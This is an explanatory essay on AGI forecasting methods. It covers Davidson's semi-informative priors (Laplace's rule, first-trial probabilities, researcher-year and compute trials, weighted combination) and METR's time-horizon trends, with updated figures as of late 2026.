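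The wages are also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu could calculate average pay at DeepMind and, for some early years, at OpenAI by dividing total spending on staff by headcount. For the other companies and years, they relied on sources such as job advertisements and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. If it made up 20%, total pay would be twice their estimate. Competition for staff can also inflate the count of researchers. If rival companies bid against each other until every salary doubles, their spending on staff doubles even if headcount stays the same, and dividing that spending by the wage of an ordinary skilled worker gives twice as many effective researchers.

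### Who should count as a researcher?

A simple headcount counts a student in the first month of a job the same as someone with twenty years' experience. This matters most when a field grows quickly. According to The Information, Anthropic's staff grew from 85 to 300 during 2023, so at least 215 of the 300, or 72%, had been there for less than a year. Many of them surely arrived with experience, but a whole field can't grow by hiring people who already work in it. In a field that doubles every year, at least half of the people joined in the past year, compared with about a tenth in a field that grows by 11% a year.

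Whitfill and Wu assume that all labour has the same quality, which they list as a limitation of their study. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with separate figures for researchers and engineers, so that economists could treat these groups as separate inputs.

Leaving engineers out of the count would be a mistake, at least at companies that train large models. An engineer who raises the chips' average speed from 28% to 35% of their peak gives colleagues 25% more compute from the same hardware, which may be worth more than most new ideas. But an engineer who builds a payment page for customers doesn't contribute to AI research, and job titles often don't show which kind of work someone does.

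A stricter count would include only people whose work is aimed at AGI. Most AI papers have narrower goals. Stanford HAI labels about 34,000 of the 258,000 publications from 2024 as generative AI, the area that includes language models, and about 118,000 as computer vision. Some papers have both labels, and neither label shows what the researchers were trying to achieve.

Researchers' intentions are a poor guide to whether their work contributes to AGI. The engineers who designed graphics chips for video games weren't trying to build AGI, but AI companies now train their models on descendants of those chips. Davidson's definition of AGI also allows for a collection of narrow programs, so a better program for reading X-rays could count as a small part of AGI. One can reasonably argue for giving such work less weight than research on general-purpose models, but nobody has a good way to choose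 the weights.

The choice between counting all AI researchers and counting only those working towards AGI affects a forecast mainly if the share working towards AGI has changed. If one in ten had always worked towards AGI, both counts would grow at the same rate. If the share has risen from one in a hundred to one in five, the narrower count grows much faster, and most of the relevant work is very recent.

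### Adding up researcher-years

Davidson's forecast uses the total number of researcher-years since the field began. A headcount describes a single day, so it has to be averaged over the year before it is added to that total. If Anthropic hired at a steady pace in 2023, it averaged a little over 190 staff and added about 190 staff-years, far fewer than its year-end headcount of 300.

Fast hiring has a slightly surprising effect on the total. In this example, the number of researchers doubles every year until the fifth year and then stays the same.

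| Year | Researchers | Total researcher-years so far | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200% |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 133% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 114% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 107% |
| 6 | 1,600 | 4,700 | 52% |
| 7 | 1,600 | 6,300 | 34% |
| 8 | 1,600 | 7,900 | 25% |

If a field's headcount doubles every year, then by the end of the fifth year more than half of all its work has happened in the past twelve months. The growth rate of the total work also approaches that of the headcount. The same happens at slower rates. If the number of AI researchers has grown by 11% a year for long enough, the total work doubles about every six and a half years, so about half of all AI research has happened since the middle of 2020.

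This makes poor records of the early decades less of a problem. Suppose the records of this small field omitted 1,000 researcher-years from before the first year. If the doubling continued for ten years, the recorded total would be 102,300, and adding the missing work would raise it by only 1%. Errors in the recent growth rate matter far more. Davidson counts each 1% rise in the total as one attempt at AGI, so a year in which the total grows by 11% contains ten or eleven attempts, while a year in which it doubles contains about 70.

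In the sixth year of the example, hiring stops and the total's percentage growth falls by half, although as many people are working as in the year before. A forecaster who follows Davidson's rule would therefore count far fewer attempts in that year. The count falls because the rule uses percentage growth. Researchers on a larger team may also hinder one another, but that is a separate reason why more researchers may not mean proportionally more progress.

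### Why paper counts no longer track human effort

Davidson's preferred source, the number of papers, was a reasonable choice in 2021 because writing a paper took a person a fairly predictable amount of work, but this is no longer true. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the main website where scientists in fields such as physics and computer science post papers before peer review, limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI tools have put in doubt the old "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers.

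ArXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years, close to Davidson's figure for AI papers, and about 40% a year over the next two. The number of scientists can't have started growing four times as fast in 2024, and Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply at repositories like arXiv.

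The increase was much larger in AI. 闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026. If the number of papers were still proportional to the number of researchers, the number of AI researchers would have more than doubled each year. ArXiv's staff also complain of "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several papers, so some of the extra papers don't even represent extra research.

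The cap won't make the paper count a reliable measure of research effort. A researcher who writes five papers a month with AI can now submit only two of them, and a rejected paper uses up part of the allowance. But as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large teams can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that the number of papers now depends on how much time arXiv's volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. The count was already unreliable before October 2026, and papers since then have been submitted under a different rule.

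Payroll records are a more reliable way to count researchers than publications, because an employee who writes ten papers with AI's help is still one employee. However, payroll records leave out any research that AI systems do themselves.

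## What can elapsed time alone tell us?

Years are much easier to count than researchers or compute. AI research went 64 years without producing AGI, from the Dartmouth conference in 1956 to 2020. Some forecasters treat those years as a series of failed attempts. Others use time only as the horizontal axis of a graph of AI capabilities, and extend the trend.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The method of counting failed attempts goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, which is too confident after only three days. For AGI, the same division gives a probability of zero, however long people keep trying, because no attempt has succeeded.

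Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

Points on a line show what follows from this. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and mark p on it at random. For each trial, drop another point at random, and call the trial a success if the point lands to the left of the mark. After n failures, the mark lies to the left of all n points, so the next trial succeeds only if its point lands further left than everything else on the line. There are then n + 2 points, counting the mark, and all of them landed at random. The newest is equally likely to be in any position, so its chance of being the leftmost is

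chance of success after n failures = 1/(n + 2)

Davidson applies this to AGI by treating each calendar year as a trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, or about 1.5%. For the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the next sixteen years:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success is the remaining 16/81, or about 20%.

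Anyone who had used the same rule at Dartmouth would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Davidson argues that a rule that starts out too optimistic is still too optimistic 64 years later, because only the observed failures lower its estimate.

The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the first ten years contain 120 trials, and the probability of AGI within them rises from 91% to over 99%. The forecast for 2036 hardly changes. After 768 months without AGI, the probability of AGI in the next 192 months is 192/961, again about 20%. With this many failures, the forecast from Laplace's rule depends almost entirely on the ratio of past time to future time, which is the same in months as in years.

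The forecasting researchers Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil have proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which removes the arbitrary unit. As trials get shorter and more numerous, Laplace's answer approaches a limit that contains only lengths of time. If T years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next t years is

t/(T + t)

For 64 years of failure and 16 years to come, this formula gives 16/80, or 20%, whether time is measured in years, months or days. It always gives a 50% chance of success within as much time again as has already passed. But it makes the early optimism worse. One month after the field began, it would have given AGI a 50% chance within the next month and a 92% chance within the next year.

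### A lower chance for the first trial

Davidson's repair is to replace Laplace's 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, which is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before anyone has observed a failure. If it is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures becomes 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The repair also solves the problem of the arbitrary time unit. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 10% chance in its first twenty years can choose the first-trial probability that produces this figure. That probability will be lower if each trial is a month than if each is a year.

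To choose a value for AGI, Davidson compares it with four groups of other achievements.

| Comparison | Suggested chance for the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | About 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
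| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first group the most relevant. Its 11 successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed, so Davidson's cautious estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. The second group is used to check for absurd results. If the same method predicted several world-changing inventions every decade, its probabilities would be too high. The third assumes that history contains just two transformations comparable to AGI. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

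Davidson calls all of these arguments weak and accepts that others could reasonably differ by at least a factor of three. He prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. The central value gives a forecast, made at the end of 2020, of 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%. The ends of the range give 1.5% and 8.9%. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% is higher because it also draws on forecasts that count researchers' work and compute.

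Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's study, notes that the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of comparisons. The record of failure matters much less. Sixty-four years without AGI lower the annual chance of achieving it only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it isn't finished.

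According to Davidson, sceptics who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% can't justify this mainly by the decades of failure to build it. Without other evidence, they must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Virtual successes and start dates

Laplace's rule gives the same answers as if two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, had come before the real ones. Davidson calls the imaginary successes virtual successes. One virtual success and 299 virtual failures give a first-trial probability of 1/300. Ten virtual successes and 2,990 virtual failures give the same probability, but it then takes ten times as many real failures to change the estimate by the same amount. The number of virtual successes, v, thus represents how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. If the first-trial probability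 is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v).

Suppose the initial estimate is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The estimate drops to 1/1100 with a tenth of a virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds both changes unreasonable because a hundred failures in a row would be only somewhat surprising, happening 37% of the time if the true chance were 1/100. For most of the study, Davidson uses one virtual success, which in this example halves the estimate to 1/200. Using half a virtual success instead would lower the 4.2% forecast for 2036 to 3.6%.

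The start date determines how many failures there are to count. Davidson tries several besides 1956.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/300 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 4.8% | 12% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth conference | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 4.1% | 8.4% |
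| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The last row counts a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt at AGI equal to the year 2020, which is hard to defend. Davidson therefore gives earlier years less weight, in proportion to the world's population, economic growth or technological progress. The average year since 1956 counts as one trial, and the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 trials, depending on the measure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is about 3%.

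With this many early failures, even Laplace's first-trial probability of 50% would give only 5% to 7% by 2036. A very early start date therefore lowers the forecast much as a low first-trial probability does. The forecast also no longer relies on time alone, because the weighting gives more weight to years when more people were alive or technology was improving faster.

### The same calculation at the end of 2026

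If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The central calculation becomes 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 10/379, so the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%.

Most of this fall comes from the shorter period. Six more years without AGI reduce the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the probability of AGI within the next sixteen years is still about 4.2%. But the estimate hasn't risen, even though AI systems have improved enormously. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that an early version of GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, could complete tasks that take over five hours. The calculation leaves out this improvement because its only new information since 2020 is that AGI has not arrived.

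Davidson pointed out in 2021 that the method ignores how capable current systems are. The best systems then were far less capable than AGI, so Davidson warned that the method's near-term forecasts were too high. With today's systems, the same omission more plausibly makes the forecast too low.

Davidson defends the method as a starting point that people can adjust for other evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks the progress since 2020 is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The odds of 10 to 369 then become 100 to 369, or a probability of 21%. If the forecaster considers it fifty times as likely, the probability is 58%. The starting point still matters, but the forecast now depends heavily on a judgement about recent progress that can't be made by counting years.

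Davidson also says that the method doesn't require believing that research resembles a series of coin tosses. A first-trial probability and a number of virtual successes together imply a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and a forecaster who judges that distribution reasonable can use it directly. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there is a 25% chance that AGI takes less than a century, a 50% chance that it takes less than three centuries, and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 2,700 years. These figures suit someone who has no idea how hard AGI is, but anyone who has watched AI improve since 2020 has some evidence about its difficulty.

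### Plotting ability against the date

A trend line uses that improvement. The best-known example is METR's graph of models' time horizons against their release dates.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt it. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

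A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% describes tasks of that length as a group rather than each individual task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

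METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. In March 2025, it reported that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or growth that reaches infinity at a particular date. METR did not fit a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings. The trend therefore does not indicate when it will end.

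In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was much shorter for recent years. The last column below shows the horizon each rate implies a year after Claude Opus 4.5, starting from that model's estimated 320 minutes.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one more year |
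|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

The three rates come from different periods on the same graph, so a forecaster has to choose which period to extrapolate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, chose one close to the longest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

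METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is close to what the trend since 2023 predicted and about twice what the trend since 2019 predicted. This is only one comparison, and METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime. Because of those new tasks, the rise in the doubling time from 89 days to 3.6 months doesn't show that progress has slowed.

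### How reliable is the trend?

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and its range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under three hours to over twelve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for several kinds of error in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

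An error that affects only the long tasks would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the horizon would be growing faster than the graph shows.

A straight line on this graph also doesn't mean that models' underlying ability has improved at a constant rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. To keep the same doubling time beyond 30 minutes, models have to improve faster than before.

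No point on the vertical axis marks AGI either. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do all jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs require knowing about earlier work and dealing with other people. To get a date for AGI from the graph, a forecaster must decide what horizon would be long enough and assume that success at these tasks carries over to other work.

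### What the date stands for

Between 2019 and 2026, companies spent more on training, hired more researchers and found more efficient algorithms. Time alone does not improve a model, so a graph of progress over time shows the combined effects of these changes.

The time axis also doesn't show when the mixture changes. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically, and AI companies have deliberately targeted them. A forecaster who extends the recent trend is therefore assuming that this kind of training will keep growing and keep working, and the trend may not apply to work that is harder to check.

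Plotting progress against compute instead of time can lead to a very different forecast. Suppose the compute used to train the largest models grew 4.5-fold a year while the horizon doubled every 196 days. The horizon then doubled each time compute grew about 2.2-fold, so plotting it against compute would have produced an equally straight line. If growth in compute later slowed to twofold a year, extrapolating from dates would still give a doubling every 196 days, but extrapolating from compute would give one about every 425 days.

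## How do researcher-years and compute become a probability of AGI?

When each calendar year counts as one trial, the growth rate of research effort doesn't affect the forecast. Davidson made two more forecasts that account for this growth, one based on researcher-years and one on compute. A trial in these forecasts is a fixed percentage increase in the input, so a year of fast growth contains more trials than a year of slow growth. The formula for counting failures stays the same, and the hard part is choosing each trial's chance of success.

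### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Davidson uses a 1% increase in R, the total number of researcher-years so far, as the unit, although a single researcher-year would be simpler. Under the Jones equation, when φ is below 1, the level of technology A is proportional to a fixed power of R, so each 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage. Davidson assumes that equal percentage increases in A have the same chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in R has the same chance too.

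This argument fails if φ is exactly 1. The logarithm of A then grows in proportion to R, so every researcher-year raises A by the same percentage, which would make the researcher-year the natural trial. Davidson replies that no data suggest that φ is exactly 1, and that a value close to 1 would not make the argument fail. With the φ of 0.8 that fits Moore's law, each 1% rise in R raises A by about 5%, and the percentage rule still holds.

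The choice of trial can change the forecast by centuries. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, and a forecaster in 1956 gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2056. With percentage trials, the probability reaches 50% around 2256 and 75% around 2856. With researcher-years as trials, it reaches 75% in 2077, because researchers do eight times as much work between 2056 and 2077 as in the field's first hundred years.

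Davidson considers such a concentrated forecast unreasonable for someone who has no idea how much work AGI will take. Treating each researcher-year as a trial also means that continued failure barely lowers the forecast. In a field growing by 11% a year, each new year adds 11% to the total number of trials, so the chance of success in the coming year would settle at about 10% and remain there even after a thousand years without AGI.

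Percentage trials also give an odd result if the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After 2100, each further 1% would take longer to accumulate than the last, and Davidson calculates a 41% chance that AGI would take more than 1.2 million years.

The percentage rule therefore suits a forecaster who can't say whether AGI needs a million researcher-years or a billion. Someone with good evidence that it needs roughly ten million should prefer a forecast that concentrates probability around the date when researchers will have done that much work.

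### From 11% growth to an 8% chance

The new kind of trial needs its own first-trial probability, which Davidson derives from the forecast based on calendar years. That forecast relied on comparisons with other technologies and ignored how fast AI research was growing. Davidson assumes it is right for a field that grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the study, therefore counts a year of growth at that rate as one trial with the old first-trial probability of 1/300.

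We can call this unit a typical year. It contains about 4.2 increases of 1%. A calendar year in which the total grows by 11% contains about 10.5 of them, so AI research fits roughly 2.5 typical years into each calendar year. The 64 years up to the end of 2020 then hold 159 failures, and the 16 years up to the end of 2036 hold another 40 trials. The probability of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

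With calendar years as trials, it was 4.2%.

| Growth in researcher-years | Typical years per calendar year | Failures by the end of 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 45 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | 1 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 290 | 72 | 11% |

Faster growth raises the number of future trials, which makes AGI by 2036 more likely, but it also raises the number of past failures, which makes each future trial less likely to succeed. The future trials have the larger effect here because growth doesn't change the 299 in the formula, which represents the forecaster's low initial expectation. Raising growth from 3% to 21% multiplies the number of trials by more than six but the probability by only about three and a half.

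If growth has been constant since 1956 and stays constant, the probability of AGI by 2036 can't exceed 20%, because there are always four past failures for every future trial. It can be higher only if growth speeds up or the forecaster ignores the early failures. For example, Davidson's high estimate from researcher-years rises from 15% to 25% when the start date moves from 1956 to 2000. Using half a virtual success, which doubles the weight of every failure, lowers the central 8% to about 6%.

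The adjustment for growth could also count the benefit of fast growth twice. If research on the historical technologies behind the 1/300 also grew unusually fast, that figure already includes some of the benefit. Davidson tried to choose the figure without taking fast growth into account, but the choice was a judgement, so it is hard to be sure he succeeded.

A more common objection is that research is not a series of independent attempts, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. Besides the stepwise model, Davidson tested a model in which AGI consists of several separate parts, each with its own series of trials. He also discusses this objection in his reply to a review by Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

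Davidson ran this test with calendar years and adjusted the parts so that AGI still had a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because nobody was likely to finish every part in the first few decades and more of the 25% therefore fell in later decades.

Like the stepwise model, this one doesn't account for how many parts are still missing, which greatly affects the probability. Laplace's rule gives one missing part a 20% chance of completion by 2036. If the parts are independent, the chance of finishing all of them by then falls to 4% for two missing parts and 0.8% for three.

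That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because even if researchers had finished 997 parts out of a thousand, its estimate for the last three would be no higher. But it does show that the objection should most worry anyone who can name several unrelated things that AI still can't do after decades of attempts by researchers.

One of the study's academic reviewers thought it gave too little attention to changes over time. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, a forecaster has to recalculate the chance of success after each one. A government hostile to AI research, or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, would also change that chance. A forecaster using Davidson's formula can account for such events only by choosing different inputs.

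### How much compute is a doubling of research worth?

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. A year without a new record contains no trials. The derivation is the same as before, with the record amount of compute in place of R.

The forecaster then needs to know how much a 1% increase in compute raises the chance of AGI. Davidson uses an exchange rate, X, which is the number of times the compute record must double to have the same chance of producing AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. The higher X is, the less a doubling of compute adds compared with a doubling of researcher-years.

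To estimate X, Davidson used an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they roughly doubled in that time. One doubling of researcher-years therefore had about the same effect as five and a half doublings of compute, and Davidson settled on an X of about 5.

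Valuing research this highly is compatible with the view, held by many people, that recent progress came from compute, because compute has grown much faster. At 11% growth, a year of research is worth about three quarters of a doubling of compute, while the largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, which is two doublings or more.

One doubling of researcher-years contains about 16.5 typical years, so with an X of 5, one doubling of compute contains 3.3. Davidson starts from the amount of compute that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, computation was 10^11 times cheaper and GPT-3's training run had cost about $4.6 million, so the compute record had doubled about 59 times, which gives 193 failed trials. The one-dollar starting point is arbitrary, but starting from $100 would raise the forecast by only about two percentage points.

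For the years to 2036, Davidson assumed that computation would become another hundred times cheaper, and considered two possibilities for spending. In the conservative case, the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million. In the aggressive case it costs $100 billion, which Davidson thought plausible only if earlier investments had paid off well. (The study's table for the aggressive case has $100 million in its heading, which is a misprint.)

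The conservative case adds 11 doublings, or 37 trials, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 37/(299 + 193 + 37), or 7%. The aggressive case adds 21 doublings, or 69 trials, so the probability is 69/(299 + 193 + 69), or 12%. Both probabilities change considerably with other exchange rates.

| Compute doublings worth one doubling of research (X) | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
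|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 12% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% |

The estimate of X comes from a single test over a single period. Davidson notes that it may be too low because it leaves out other benefits of research, such as new kinds of model. The estimate also depends on which researchers one counts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency in language models rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings. If the researcher-years behind this gain grew by 11% a year, X is about 9. If they doubled every year, as the staff of some leading laboratories did, they doubled seven times and X is only about 1.4. Uncertainty over how to count researchers can therefore change the forecast from compute by a factor of about three.

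Davidson's central estimate from compute is 15%, compared with roughly 10% from averaging the two spending cases. That average gets only a quarter of the weight in the central estimate. The rest goes to three methods that use biological estimates of the compute AGI might need and give probabilities between 12% and 22%. Two of the three also exclude every failure before training runs reached 10^21 FLOP, a threshold that GPT-3 exceeded by a factor of about 300, so they count very few failures.

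The economist Robin Hanson begins *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers that scatter them and force readers to dig. The 15% is a good example of this problem. It looks like the result of counting compute, so a reader can easily miss that much of it comes from a late start date.

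### Combining the three forecasts

The central probabilities of AGI by 2036 are 4% from calendar years, 8% from researcher-years and 15% from compute. Davidson combines them by giving each a weight, and reserves some weight for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The low and high estimates use different weights and different inputs.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
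| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

A forecaster would have chosen these weights in 1956 and must change them as years pass without AGI. In the central case, the calendar-year method gave an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020 and the researcher-year method gave 65%, so the absence of AGI favours the calendar-year method. Someone who started with half the weight on each would have 44% on researcher-years by 2020. The shift is larger for methods that gave AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2020. With an X of 1, a forecast from compute made AGI by then very likely, so its weight would fall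 from 50% to 23%.

Davidson at first thought that this updating was optional, but found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, suppose someone thinks a button is equally likely to be broken, and never make a sound, or to work and make a sound on half of all presses. If the weights on these two possibilities never change, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, and the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. But that chance can't be above 50%, because the person also believes there is a 50% chance that the button is broken.

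The starting weights have no such justification, and Davidson says they come from intuition. But their influence is limited. With the central inputs, any set of weights on the three methods gives a probability between 4% and 15%, unless it also puts more weight on AGI being impossible. The first-trial probability matters at least as much. Changing it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year forecast from 1.5% to 9%.

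Davidson regards both ends of the range from 1% to 18% as quite extreme, because one combines several cautious choices and the other several bold ones. The range is not a confidence interval. The combined forecast rises slowly after 2036, reaching about 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because Davidson assumed that growth in the number of researchers would drop to 4.3% after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run would stop rising.

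The reviewer who wanted more attention to changes over time was commenting on a version of the study with a central estimate of around 7%. The reviewer thought this was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but would not have bet money on it. The reviewer objected to using a single number at all, because it doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin will both give heads a 50% chance. The reviewer would have kept a set of weighted forecasts and used a decision rule that accounts for the disagreement between them.

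Davidson replied with an example of how this could affect a decision. In it, one of five equally weighted forecasts implies that AGI is near, and the other four imply that it is far away. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away. Not investing is worth 1 in either case. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who goes by the average will not invest. But someone who wants to limit the worst possible regret will invest, because wrongly holding back loses 2 and wrongly investing loses 1.

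Davidson accepted that a single probability does not suit every decision rule, but defended it as the simplest place to start. Comparing decision rules properly would also have required estimating what each action is worth if AGI comes early or late, which is a much larger project.

### The assumed inputs and the actual ones

At the end of 2026, ten of the forecast's sixteen years remain, but some of its assumptions about inputs already look too low. Davidson's assumption that the number of researchers would grow by 11% a year has held up fairly well for the field as a whole, where AI publications grew by about 9% a year from 2013 to 2024. It was far too low for the leading companies, where total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

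Spending passed Davidson's conservative assumption of $100 million for 2036 more than a decade early. GPT-4.5's final training run cost about $130 million if we use the lowest values in Epoch AI's ranges for its chips, training time and rental price. With the highest values, it cost $1.2 billion, which also exceeds the central forecast.

Compute also grew faster than Davidson assumed. The conservative case implies that the largest training run grows about 1.6-fold a year, and the aggressive case about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI found growth of four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024.

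One might expect this to raise the forecast sharply, but the extra compute had already been used by the end of 2026 without producing AGI. Suppose the record grew 4.5-fold a year from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026. That is 13 doublings, which with an X of 5 count as 43 more failures and lower the chance of success in the next typical year from 1/493 to about 1/536. The probability of AGI by 2036 then depends on what happens next:

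| Growth in the largest training run after 2026 | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | 4% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5% |
| 4.5-fold a year | 12% |

The last row requires the largest run to grow more than three-million-fold in ten years, which would be very hard when the world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly. The researcher-year method, with growth still at 11%, gives 5%. Davidson calculated in 2021 that the combined forecast would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, mostly because less time would be left.

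Under this method, the rapid growth in compute since 2020 is weak evidence that AGI is hard to build, because each model that sets a compute record without reaching AGI counts as a series of failures. The count is the same whether the model can barely write a paragraph or can do a week of a programmer's work.

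## Is there an amount of compute that would be enough?

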